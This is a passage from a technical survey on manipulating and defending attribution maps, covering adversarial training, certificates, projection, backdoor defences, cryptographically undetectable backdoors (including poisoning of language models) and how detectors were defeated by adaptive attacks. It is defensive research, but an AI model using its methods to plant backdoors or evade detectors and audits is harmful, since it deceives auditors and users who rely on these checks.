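Adversarial training does less well on other measures of stability. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) studied the plain gradient and integrated gradients on three image datasets. Adding random noise to an image changed the maps of adversarially trained networks less than those of ordinary networks, which fits the results for Grad-CAM. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the model's outputs. A high value means that the map changes although the outputs hardly do. For the plain gradient, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on pictures of clothing, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette, a set of ten easy classes from ImageNet.

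The two findings are compatible, because adversarial training also makes the outputs less sensitive. Suppose some noise used to change the map by 10 per cent and the outputs by 5 per cent, a ratio of 2. If training reduces these changes to 6 and 2 per cent, the map is steadier, but the ratio has risen to 3. For a defender worried about a false map, the 6 per cent matters more than the ratio. The ratio still matters to someone who uses the map to explain the prediction, because a high ratio means the map changes much more than the prediction does.

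Bhusal and colleagues reduced the problem by blurring the grids of numbers inside the network during adversarial training. This lowered the measure on all three datasets, to 11.77, 2.54 and 2.77 for the plain gradient, but it stayed higher than with ordinary training. On ImageNette, adversarial training had already lowered accuracy from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent, and blurring lowered it further to 66.6.

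Sixty-five graduate students then rated how far each map made them trust the model's classification, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with the blurring. These ratings show that people find the maps more convincing, but not that the maps are harder to falsify, since the main tests used random noise rather than attacks on maps.

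Adversarial training is appealing partly because it makes gradient maps sparse, with high scores on few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove why this happens in two-layer networks. If an attacker may move every feature by up to ε, the output of a linear model can change by up to ε · Σ|wᵢ|, where the wᵢ are the model's weights and also its gradient. Training against that attacker therefore favours a small sum of absolute weights, and penalties on such sums are known to push many of the terms to zero. The proof extends this idea to two-layer networks as the data and the number of neurons grow and ε shrinks. It explains why the maps look cleaner, but not why they are harder to manipulate.

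### Proving how far a map can move

The tests described so far cannot rule out a better attack. A certificate does this by proving that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the map by more than a stated amount.

The first certificate for maps came from Levine and colleagues in 2019, as Anani, Lorenz and colleagues recount in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025). It uses a variant of SmoothGrad and guarantees a minimum overlap between the top k pixels before and after an attack. In the simplest form of the idea, the defender marks the highest-scoring pixels in the map of each noisy copy and records how often each pixel receives a mark. If a pixel's share of marks is p, an attacker who moves the image by an L₂ distance of ρ can lower this share to no less than

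Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ)

and can raise it to no more than the same expression with a plus sign. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose one pixel has a share of 95 per cent, another has 20 per cent, and ρ = σ. The attacker can push the first down to 74 per cent at most and the second up to 56 per cent at most, so the second cannot overtake the first. Comparisons like this one establish how many of the top k pixels must stay there.

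Anani and colleagues give a verdict on every pixel instead of a single number for the image. A pixel counts as important if it is among the top K per cent in more than a share τ of the noisy copies, and as unimportant if it is outside them in more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains. The verdicts hold, up to a small probability of error that the defender chooses, for every change with an L₂ size below

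R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

The method needs only the finished attribution maps, so it works with any way of producing them. Anani and colleagues applied it to 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the outputs, had the best balance of stable verdicts, correct location and relevance to the prediction.

The guaranteed distance can be much smaller than the attacks. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.9, R is 0.32 on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, each value can change by only about a fifth of one brightness level. An attack that moves every value by 8 levels has a size of 12.2. Even with τ = 0.99, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of 5.2 to cover this attack. That is about five times the whole range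 from black to white and would leave nothing of the image.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, also object that existing certificates rely on heavily smoothed models and often guarantee too little. They propose a probabilistic guarantee called soft stability, and report a better balance between accuracy and stability with only mild smoothing. Soft stability may be a good way to compare explanation methods, but it is weaker protection against an attacker, who will look for the exceptions it permits.

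Wicker and colleagues calculate with ranges instead of using noise. For example, a single neuron might compute f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at the input (0.5, 0.2). If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1, the sum inside the neuron stays between 0.5 and 1.1. Because the sum is always positive, the gradient is (2, −1) for every input the attacker can reach. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3, the sum can drop to −0.1, where ReLU's slope is 0. The defender then knows only that the first attribution score lies between 0 and 2 and the second between −1 and 0.

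The same calculation works for changed parameters. If the input stays fixed and each weight can change by 10 per cent, the sum lies between 0.68 and 0.92. The first score is then between 1.8 and 2.2, and the second between −1.1 and −0.9.

In a deep network, Wicker and colleagues carry such ranges forward through all layers to the output and then back to the input, which gives a range for every score. To rule out a targeted attack, they check that even the map within these ranges that is closest to the target map is too far from it. To rule out an untargeted attack, they check that even the map furthest from the original is close enough to it. The check takes only about as much computation as four ordinary predictions. But the ranges are wider than necessary, so a failed check does not mean that an attack exists.

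For networks with ordinary training, the ranges are too wide to prove anything useful. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the ranges to the training loss, which keeps them narrow. This produced certificates on all six datasets. Accuracy did not fall on the income and credit data, but it fell by about 5 per cent on pictures of skin conditions and 3 per cent on chest X-rays. On handwritten digits, it fell by about 2 per cent for every 0.01 added to the input range in training.

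Tests on the medical images used certificates for changes of up to 0.025 per pixel value, or about 6 brightness levels. This is close to the size of real attacks, but the images had at most 2,352 pixel values, compared with 150,528 in a typical ImageNet photograph.

The limit on parameter changes was 2.5 per cent of each weight. Wicker and colleagues point out that there will always be some set of weights beyond the limit that falsifies the gradient. The certificate might help against someone who can make only small changes to a finished model, but an attacker who trains the model has no reason to stay within 2.5 per cent.

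### A perfectly stable map can be useless

When Wicker and colleagues made their penalty extremely strong on a simple two-feature problem, the network became a linear model. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so no change to the input can alter the map. The map is correct, but because it is identical for every input, it can't show why a particular input received its label.

A constant map would be even worse in a detector. If Grad-CAM highlighted the centre of every picture, SentiNet would always cut out the centre and never find a trigger in the corner. Chen's penalty, as Hahnemann and colleagues adapted it, does not prevent this because it compares the maps of the clean and the attacked image under the same network. A network that gives every image the same map therefore has a penalty of zero. For this reason, Hahnemann and colleagues' own versions measure the distance from the original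 network's maps.

The method of Singh and colleagues has a similar weakness. A map that copied the image would fully satisfy their aim and would change no more than the image does, but it would contain no information about the model. They partly guard against this by training the map for the highest-scoring wrong class not to resemble the image.

Noppel and Wressnegger show that even a rule requiring identical maps only for nearby inputs forces the same map on all inputs connected by small steps. For example, one can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a truck through small changes to one pixel at a time. If no step may change the map, the truck ends up with the dog's map. A usable rule has to let the maps of nearby inputs differ a little, so that the differences can add up between distant inputs.

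### Stable maps can help an attacker

Even a sensible stability rule can help an attacker who wants to change the label and keep the map. Noppel and Wressnegger argue that the map should be free to change when the predicted class changes, for example from dog to cat, because it then explains a different prediction. The table shows which attacks each rule would stop if a system satisfied it for every input the attacker could produce.

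| Rule for two nearby inputs | Prediction-preserving attack | Explanation-preserving attack | Dual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maps must be similar | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| The maps must be similar if the class is the same | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| The maps must differ if the class differs | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |

A stronger certificate for the first rule more fully guarantees that a detector will detect nothing unusual in an explanation-preserving attack. Combining the second and third rules stops every attacker except the dual attacker, who can choose a different map that fits the false label.

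There is slight evidence of the first problem in the results of Hahnemann and colleagues. They also ran an attack that aimed only to change the label. It moved the Grad-CAM map by an average error of 0.061 in the undefended network, but by only 0.035 in the network defended with PGD-AT. Part of the drop is due to failed attacks, but a detector that looks for disturbed maps would still have a smaller change to detect in the defended network.

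One reply is that the defender should make the predictions robust. If no nearby input has a different class, explanation-preserving and dual attacks are both impossible, and the second rule handles the attacks that remain. This is logically correct, but robust predictions are not enough without the second rule, because a robust prediction does not guarantee a stable map, as the two-feature model shows. Singh and colleagues prove only the reverse connection. If a method's scores add up to the class score, the class score cannot change by more than the total change in the map.

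In practice, the second part seems to be the easier one, since ordinary adversarial training steadied the maps in most of these tests. The first part is where the reply falls short. Hahnemann and colleagues ran an explanation-preserving attack on the same defended networks, with these results:

| Training method | Correct before the attack | Correct under attack | Correlation between the maps before and after |
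|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 0% | 0.997 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 35.0% | 0.88 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 31.2% | 0.89 |
| MART | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.88 |

The attacker still changed the label of about half the images that the defended networks had classified correctly, and the maps stayed close to normal on average. Adversarial training therefore protected the labels of roughly half the images, but a detector that relies on Grad-CAM has little to detect in the images whose labels changed. A larger network might resist more of these attacks, but the operator of an image filter would have to test this before relying on it.

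An auditor is in a better position, because a company under audit will probably use a prediction-preserving attack, which changes the map but not the model's prediction. Stable maps protect against that attack and don't make any other attack the auditor is likely to face easier. This holds only if the company can manipulate the inputs but not the model. A company that also supplies the model can train it to produce maps that are stable but false.

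## What protects attribution maps against manipulated parameters?

When every real input satisfies x₁ = x₂, the models f = x₂ and f = x₁ make identical predictions on real inputs, but their gradient maps are (0, 1) and (1, 0). A defender who knows that the two features are always equal can remove this difference. Real inputs vary only in the direction in which both features increase equally, and projecting either map onto that direction gives (½, ½).

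### Keeping the part of the map that lies along the data

Anders and colleagues, who proved that an attacker can control almost the whole map, proposed this remedy and call it tangent-space projection. Close to any real input, the data manifold is nearly flat. A few perpendicular directions q₁, …, q_d, each of length 1, then describe how real inputs can vary there. The projected map is

ĥ(x; θ) = Σᵢ (qᵢ · h(x; θ)) qᵢ

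In the example, the only direction is (0.71, 0.71). The map (0, 1) has a component of 0.71 in that direction, so it projects to 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (½, ½). The extreme map (1000, −999) has the same component, so it also projects to (½, ½).

Two models with the same output everywhere on the manifold must also have the same slopes along it, so their projected maps are identical.

With projection, the bank that added tax paid as a third feature can no longer hide its discrimination. Its original and manipulated weights for gender, income and tax both project to about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), which gives gender 88 per cent of the total score.

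For images, the defender has to estimate the directions. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues found an image's nearest neighbours in the training data and fitted a 30-dimensional flat surface through them. This failed on CIFAR-10, where even an image's nearest neighbours look quite different from it. For that dataset, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, and used the directions in which the rebuilt image moves when the code changes slightly. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. They describe this step as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

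They also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trained the model to falsify the projected map directly. The projected maps moved much less towards the target than ordinary maps did, even when the attacker gave the map term more than twice its usual weight.

The guarantee holds only if real inputs fill the manifold without gaps. An entry such as gender, coded as 0 or 1, leaves a gap between its two values. A model such as f = 3x² − 2x³ can therefore still use gender without the attribution map showing it, because the model's slope is zero at both values and projecting a zero slope still gives zero.

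Projection could even harm a trigger detector. Suppose the model is f = x + 10t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The defender's clean data all have t = 0, so adding the trigger moves an input off the data manifold. The unprojected map, (1, 10), exposes the trigger, but the projected map, (1, 0), hides it. Anders and colleagues did not test backdoors. Their method seems better suited to an auditor who wants to know how a model treats ordinary applicants than to a defence like SentiNet.

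### Replacing missing features with realistic values

The same idea applies to SHAP, whose reference values often produce unrealistic inputs. For the input (3, 3) and a reference value of 0, SHAP gives f = x₂ the scores (0, 3) and f = x₁ the scores (3, 0). The defender can instead fill in only values that fit the remaining features. If x₁ = 3 remains, x₂ must also be 3, so removing either feature alone does not change the output. Removing both lowers the output to its average, say 0. SHAP splits this drop equally between the two features, so both models get the scores (1.5, 1.5).

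Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a general limit. For Shapley values and d features, the maps of two models f and f′ satisfy

‖h(x; f) − h(x; f′)‖ ≤ 2√d · (largest difference between the outputs of f and f′)

With ordinary reference values, the largest difference is taken over all possible inputs, including unrealistic ones, but replacement values that fit the remaining features limit it to realistic inputs. This explains how Slack and colleagues could fool SHAP with a model that behaved differently on artificial queries, and why realistic replacement values should expose it.

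Unlike the certificate by Wicker and colleagues, which limits how far the weights may move, the result by Lin and colleagues limits how far the outputs may move. It can reassure someone who has compressed a trusted model. If compression changes the outputs of a model with 14 features by at most 0.01 on realistic inputs, the model's attribution map moves by at most 0.075. But a single realistic input on which the two models give opposite answers raises the limit to about 7.5, which is useless for scores that add up to at most 1. Lin and colleagues call their limits conservative.

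Replacing features with realistic values requires the defender to estimate which values occur together, which is difficult and error-prone. This replacement can also make the map easier to manipulate through the input, because a small change in one feature may greatly change which values fit it. A defender who expects attacks through both parameters and inputs therefore cannot assume that one choice of replacement values is best against both.

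### Adding noise

A defender who suspects a backdoor could add noise to every input to try to disrupt the trigger. Noppel and colleagues tested this on a backdoor that changes both the label and the map. The attack's success rate began to fall only when the noise reached 2.5 standard deviations, but accuracy on clean images had already begun to fall at 0.25.

They then tried SmoothGrad, with 50 noisy copies, against a backdoor they had trained to falsify the plain gradient. SmoothGrad raised the error between the map and the attacker's target by 0.112, compared with an error of about 2 for unrelated maps. This small benefit disappeared when they included SmoothGrad in the attacker's training. The trigger then changed the label every time, the error was 0.011, and the model still classified 90 per cent of clean images correctly.

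Heo and colleagues' models had lost far more accuracy when they were manipulated to fool SmoothGrad. The networks, images and attackers' aims all differed. Heo and colleagues wanted false maps for every image, whereas a backdoor has to change the model's behaviour only around images that contain the trigger.

### Using several explanation methods

An attack that targets one explanation method seldom works against an unrelated one, so a defender could choose a method at random or run several. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, propose averaging the maps from several methods after rescaling each map so that its scores add up to 1.

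Their argument for the mean is statistical. If a true map exists, the squared error of the average map is never larger than the average squared error of the separate maps. For example, if a pixel's true score is 0.5 and two methods give 0.2 and 0.6, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. The mean score, 0.4, has a squared error of 0.01. This argument concerns ordinary errors, so an attacker who pushes all the maps in the same direction might still succeed.

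In tests on 100 ImageNet photographs, Rieger and Hansen averaged the maps from the plain gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each layer. Their attacker could see the weights and knew exactly how the defender combined the methods. The averaged map still stayed closer to the original than any single method's map.

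But Rieger and Hansen assume that the attacker can change only the input, not the weights, and they note that attacks through the weights transfer better between methods. Noppel and colleagues trained one model to fool the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM together. When the trigger changed both the label and the map, the error between the map and the attacker's target was between 0.03 and 0.05 for all three methods. Averaging the maps does not remove the attacker's square if every map shows it.

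The joint attack was less successful when the attacker wanted to change the label and keep the original map. The error then ranged from 0.07 to 0.76, depending on the explanation method. An error of 0.76 means a correlation of 0.62 with the original map, which might be low enough to notice if the defender knew the original map.

Using several methods therefore helps most when the attacker cannot predict which ones the defender will use. The defender could choose them after receiving the model and keep the choice secret. Differences between the maps do not prove an attack, however, because explanation methods often produce different maps for unmanipulated models too.

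### Replacing batch normalisation

Another approach is to repair the model itself. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a steady range. During use, such a layer computes

output = γ · (input − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

for each channel, the grid of numbers that one filter produces. The mean and standard deviation come from training, and so do γ and β.

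Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, compared 36 attacked networks with their originals, layer by layer. The other weights changed less when the attacker could train the batch normalisation parameters γ and β than when these were fixed or the batch normalisation layers were missing. They concluded that part of the backdoor resides in γ and β. Their defence, which needs no retraining, removes both parameters and computes the mean and standard deviation from the images the network is currently processing.

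They tested the defence on Noppel and colleagues' backdoors. Each trigger had worked on every image before the repair. The table gives the attack success rate after the repair, followed by the accuracy on images with the trigger.

| Images and attack | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dual | 4%, 75% | 1%, 84% | 1%, 85% |
| CIFAR-10, explanation-preserving | 3%, 41% | 0%, 83% | 1%, 89% |
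| Traffic signs, dual | 0%, 95% | 0%, 95% | 0%, 94% |
| Traffic signs, explanation-preserving | 57%, 25% | 0%, 95% | 0%, 95% |

The maps recovered as well. On CIFAR-10, when the trigger changed only the Grad-CAM map, the repair cut the error from 0.33 to 0.05. The defence was less reliable for backdoors aimed at the plain gradient, as the traffic-sign results show. It also works best on groups of more than five images, and each image's label and map then depend partly on the others in its group.

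For comparison, Kadir and colleagues trained networks with softplus. Softplus helps against manipulated inputs, but it gave no protection against manipulated parameters, as the triggers still changed the label at least 93 per cent of the time.

Their adaptive tests are less convincing. They tested one attacker who leaves the batch normalisation values alone and another who installs the defender's replacement layers before planting the backdoor. In both cases, accuracy on clean images fell from about 91 per cent to between 11 and 47 per cent, so anyone who tested the model would reject it. But 11 per cent is close to chance for ten classes, so the attacker's training may simply have failed, and a better attack may still be possible.

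Another of their experiments supports this doubt. When they attacked networks without batch normalisation, or with fixed γ and β, the triggers changed the label 86 to 100 per cent of the time. An attacker who chooses the network's design could therefore leave out the layers that the defence replaces. Kadir and colleagues also did not test an attacker who trains a backdoor to work both before and after the replacement. The defence seems useful against existing backdoors, but it is uncertain how well it protects against an attacker who expects it.

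### Searching for the backdoor

Several general backdoor defences do not use attribution maps. Fang and Choromanska tested four of them against their own backdoors, which change the map but leave the label correct.

Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign a given class to almost any image. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern is probably a trigger. The defence detected none of the backdoors, which is expected because their triggers do not change the label. We can therefore infer little from this result about how well it detects backdoors that change both the label and the map.

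In a test on 320 pairs of images with and without the trigger, activation clustering could hardly separate the two groups in most cases. Detection was easier in this test than in practice, because someone who has downloaded a model normally has no examples of the trigger.

Fine-pruning relies on the observation that a backdoor often uses neurons that are nearly inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, measures each neuron's average activity and removes the least active ones. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested this pruning step on ordinary backdoors and stopped pruning once accuracy dropped by more than 4 per cent. Attack success fell from 99 to 0 per cent for faces, from 77 to 13 per cent for speech and from 98 to 35 per cent for traffic signs. They also described an attack that takes the pruning into account.

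Fine-pruning was much less effective against Fang and Choromanska's backdoors. When the trigger produced a fixed target map, the attack kept working until pruning had damaged the model's accuracy. Pruning sometimes made the attack more successful when the trigger only had to lower the highest scores.

The last defence smooths the image to remove the trigger. It did not help with the bird photographs, whose trigger was a photo filter covering the whole picture. For the chest X-rays, Fang and Choromanska smoothed as strongly as they could while keeping the model's AUC at 0.80 or above. The table shows how often the trigger still falsified the map.

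| Attack on the X-ray model | Explanation method | Before smoothing | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target map | Grad-CAM | 83.7% | 17.5% |
| Fixed target map | Plain gradient | 75.0% | 19.6% |
| Fixed target map | VisualBackProp | 94.0% | 15.7% |
| Lower the highest scores | Grad-CAM | 88.0% | 53.8% |
| Lower the highest scores | Plain gradient | 63.1% | 27.1% |
| Lower the highest scores | VisualBackProp | 99.2% | 73.7% |

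VisualBackProp traces the network's activity back to the image without using gradients. Fang and Choromanska conclude that none of the four defences is effective, but smoothing stopped most of the attacks with a fixed target map. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.82 after smoothing, compared with 0.837 for the original network. A hospital might accept that loss, but it would need to know that the trigger consists of fine lines rather than something smoothing leaves intact.

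### Comparing with a clean reference model

Some defenders have a trusted model to compare with. For example, a company that sends its own network to a contractor for further training can compare the returned version's weights, labels and maps with those of the original.

Changed weights are weak evidence of an attack, because honest training changes them too. Kadir and colleagues compared weights to understand the attacks, and did not test whether the comparison could distinguish an attacked network from an honestly retrained one. They warn that an attack may work through even a negligible change in a batch normalisation layer.

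Maps of clean images are also weak evidence of tampering. In the tests by Noppel and colleagues, the backdoored model's Grad-CAM maps of clean images had a correlation of about 0.96 with the original model's. A defender would need to know how much a harmless update usually changes the maps before treating a difference this size as suspicious.

Running both models on the inputs that arrive during use is more informative, because some of these may contain the trigger. The defender should compare labels as well as maps, since comparing only maps would miss an explanation-preserving backdoor, the kind that evades SentiNet.

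The two models will also disagree on some harmless inputs, particularly if the suspect model is more accurate, so someone has to examine the disagreements. If the trusted model were good enough for every input, the defender could use it and discard the suspect one. The comparison makes most sense when the trusted model is older or less accurate but still right about most inputs.

### Establishing where the model came from

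Tests on a finished model leave many gaps, so defenders can try to control how the model is made. A publisher can sign the model file with a secret key, and users can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder could replace a plain checksum along with the file, but a valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's key approved this exact file. Neither method protects against a dishonest publisher.

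A defender who trains the model no longer depends on that publisher, but still depends on the suppliers of the data, the software and any public network used as a starting point. If the defender keeps a record of the data, software and starting network, they can repeat the training later and compare the results, although small differences in hardware can change the weights even without an attack.

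### Proving that a map came from a particular model

An outside customer usually cannot control the training or see the weights. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, developed a system that lets a bank keep its model secret and still prove that it computed a LIME map correctly. The system uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. It works as follows:

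1. Before it serves any customers, the bank publishes a commitment to its weights. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the bank from substituting others later. The structure of the network is public.
2. The bank commits to a random number, and the customer sends another with the loan application. Together they determine the altered copies that LIME uses, so the bank cannot pick copies that give a flattering map.
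3. The bank returns its prediction, the map and a proof that the map follows from the committed weights.
4. The customer's software checks the proof.

Checking LIME's linear formula takes less computation than fitting it again, because the proof only has to show that no other formula would fit the copies much better.

In the tests, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The proof was about 13 kilobytes long. But the neural networks had only two hidden layers of 16 neurons and at most 23 input features. They contained fewer than a thousand weights, while image classifiers have millions. The proof system also required rounding the weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent.

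This would stop the lender from explaining decisions about men with one surrogate and decisions about women with another, because every map has to come from the committed model. If the lender also commits to LIME's settings, it cannot change them from one customer to the next. It could still commit to flattering settings at the start, so an auditor or regulator should choose the settings.

The proof does not show that the committed model is free of manipulation. Yadav and colleagues say that a bank could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking maps, and their system would then prove that the bank computed those maps correctly. Makrut, the attack on LIME by Hegde and colleagues, is an example of this kind of manipulation.

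Yadav and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs of training as the missing part. Such a proof could show that the weights came from a stated training procedure and dataset, which would rule out a hidden term in the training objective that rewards false maps. It would not show that the dataset was free of poisoned images.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a complete inspection of the weights may not reveal a backdoor.

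An attacker can add a hidden check for a digital signature to any model, so that the backdoor responds only when certain details of the input form a valid signature. Without the secret key, finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature. Defenders who can only query the model therefore can't distinguish the backdoored version from the original.

The other result applies to defenders who have the weights and the training data, but only for certain learning methods, which draw a set of features at random and then learn how to combine them. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly. A proof of training would therefore also have to cover the random numbers. The trainer and the auditor might solve this by generating them jointly,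 as the bank and the customer do in ExpProof.

These results are about false predictions, but they also limit what maps can reveal. Computing and examining maps for ordinary inputs is an efficient test of the model, so if no efficient test can detect the backdoor, the maps cannot reveal it either. The proofs are less restrictive for defences that examine inputs during use, because a triggered input gives the defender information that inspecting the model alone does not.

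*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned training data. The attacker's training procedure turns labelled examples into a model that recognises the trigger, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to reconstruct the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

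Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the trigger depended on a secret that is hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The result does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. It also assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko expects these to come from testers who deliberately attack the model or from investigating an incident, so a user who has just downloaded a model would usually have none.

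## How should an explanation-based defence be tested?

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector called AmI for adversarial photographs of faces. They assumed that a face-recognition network identifies a normal face by features that people can name, such as the eyes and nose, but misidentifies an adversarial one for other reasons. AmI works in four steps:

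1. It replaces a feature, say the nose, with other people's noses and notes which neurons change a lot.
2. It copies the original nose onto other faces and notes which neurons hardly change. It treats the neurons on both lists as the ones tied to the nose.
3. It makes a second version of the network in which the neurons tied to facial features respond more strongly and the others more weakly.
4. It rejects any photograph for which the two versions name different people.

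AmI selects neurons instead of scoring pixels, but like the detectors that read attribution maps, it relies on the attack leaving a detectable trace. Tao and colleagues reported that it detected an average of 94 per cent of adversarial photographs across seven attacks and wrongly rejected 9.91 per cent of normal ones.

A few months later, Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced the detection rate to zero without designing an attack for AmI. Carlini picked a wrong person at random and perturbed the photograph until the original network classified it as that person with high confidence. If both versions of the network then classified it as the same wrong person, the photograph evaded detection. If not, Carlini started again. This worked for every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts.

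If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that each had a chance of just under 3 per cent. A tester who made one attempt per photograph would then have recorded a detection rate of about 97 per cent, close to the published figure. But an attacker can keep trying, and can do so in private with a copy of the detector. An outsider without a copy might have to submit dozens of photographs, which could attract attention.

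The original paper also set no limit on how far an attacker may change a photograph. Its authors told Carlini privately that they had meant a limit of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 brightness levels. Without a stated limit, nobody can tell whether a successful attack refutes the claim.

### Changing the detector after the attack

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, tried to reproduce both results. AmI's β setting controls how much it strengthens the chosen neurons. With the default value of 60, the detector caught 19 per cent of one set of adversarial patches, compared with 97 per cent in the original paper. To match the published rates, they had to use β = 8 for patches, 12 and 14 for two attacks that perturb the whole image, and 16.5 and 19 for patches shaped like glasses. A defender can't choose β this way without knowing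 which attack to expect.

They also found that β = 5 caught all the photographs that had passed at β = 60, and concluded that AmI can still detect Carlini's attack. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the photographs had been selected to pass the old detector, and Ma and colleagues made no new ones for the changed version. They also didn't report how many normal photographs the changed version rejects. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack comes after the defence is complete, and if the designers then change the defence, the attacker must know the new version. The final attack loses its value as a test if the designers keep adjusting the defence to pass it.

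Researchers still build on AmI, for example in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025). The idea may have merit, but these experiments don't establish it.

### Why adaptive tests can also mislead

By 2020, most designers of defences tested them against attackers who knew how the defences worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed such a test. They defeated all 13 using only known techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

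One of the 13 defences was a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how much the class scores change. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce unusual images. Some stop as soon as the label changes, so the image lies close to the boundary between two classes and noise easily changes its label. Others continue until the network is abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed the attacked image until its class scores matched those of a normal image from another class. Detection fell to 17 per cent. When they also made the scores match under noise, detection fell to zero, below the rate at which the detector rejected normal images.

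The same idea could defeat the SHAP-signature detector by Fidel and colleagues, who expected adaptive attacks on it to be difficult. A signature depends only on the values of the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer. If an attacker perturbs a picture of a car until those values match those of a normal picture of a cat, the signatures also match, and the attacker doesn't need to differentiate SHAP. A test would have to show whether a small enough perturbation can do this. Tramèr and colleagues note that such matching is hard on adversarially trained networks.

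Another of the 13 defences deliberately made gradients useless. In each layer, it kept only the largest values and set the rest to zero, so the output jumped whenever there was a change in which values were kept. The designers ran attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0 per cent accuracy under attack for their best network. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent.

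Randomness can also make a defence look stronger than it is. One classifier mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of unaltered images because it used random numbers, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong. A detector that uses LIME maps may have the same weakness, because LIME draws a new random sample on every run. If the detector misses an attacked image 10 per cent of the time, independently on each run, the image has an 88 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 submissions.

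*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Its tool searches for the best attack it can assemble from reusable parts. On 10 of the 24 defended models tested, it found between 3.0 and 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples than the standard automatic attack, and it did about as well or better on the rest. A tester could start with such a tool but would need to extend it to attribution maps, because it was built to attack predictions.

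### An undefended network that looked robust

Attacks on maps can go wrong in more ways, because the attacker pursues two aims at once. Before testing any defences, Hahnemann and colleagues compared three ways of attacking the label and the Grad-CAM map together. The obvious one pushes the image away from its correct class. The other two push it towards a specific wrong class, which is either picked at random or the one to which the network already gives the highest probability among the wrong classes.

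They tried 1,000 combinations of settings for each strategy. The table shows the results on ordinary networks with no defence. In the dual attack, the attacker wanted the map to show a square.

| Strategy | Dual attack: labels still correct | Dual attack: fooling rate | Explanation-preserving attack: labels still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the correct class | 12.7% | 22.6% | 62.8% |
| Towards a random wrong class | 0.8% | 97.6% | 0.9% |
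| Towards the most likely wrong class | 0% | 99.3% | 0% |

A tester who knew only the obvious strategy would conclude that the undefended network resists most attacks that preserve the map. That network would even seem better than the adversarially trained networks, which kept between 31 and 38 per cent of labels correct under the strongest strategy.

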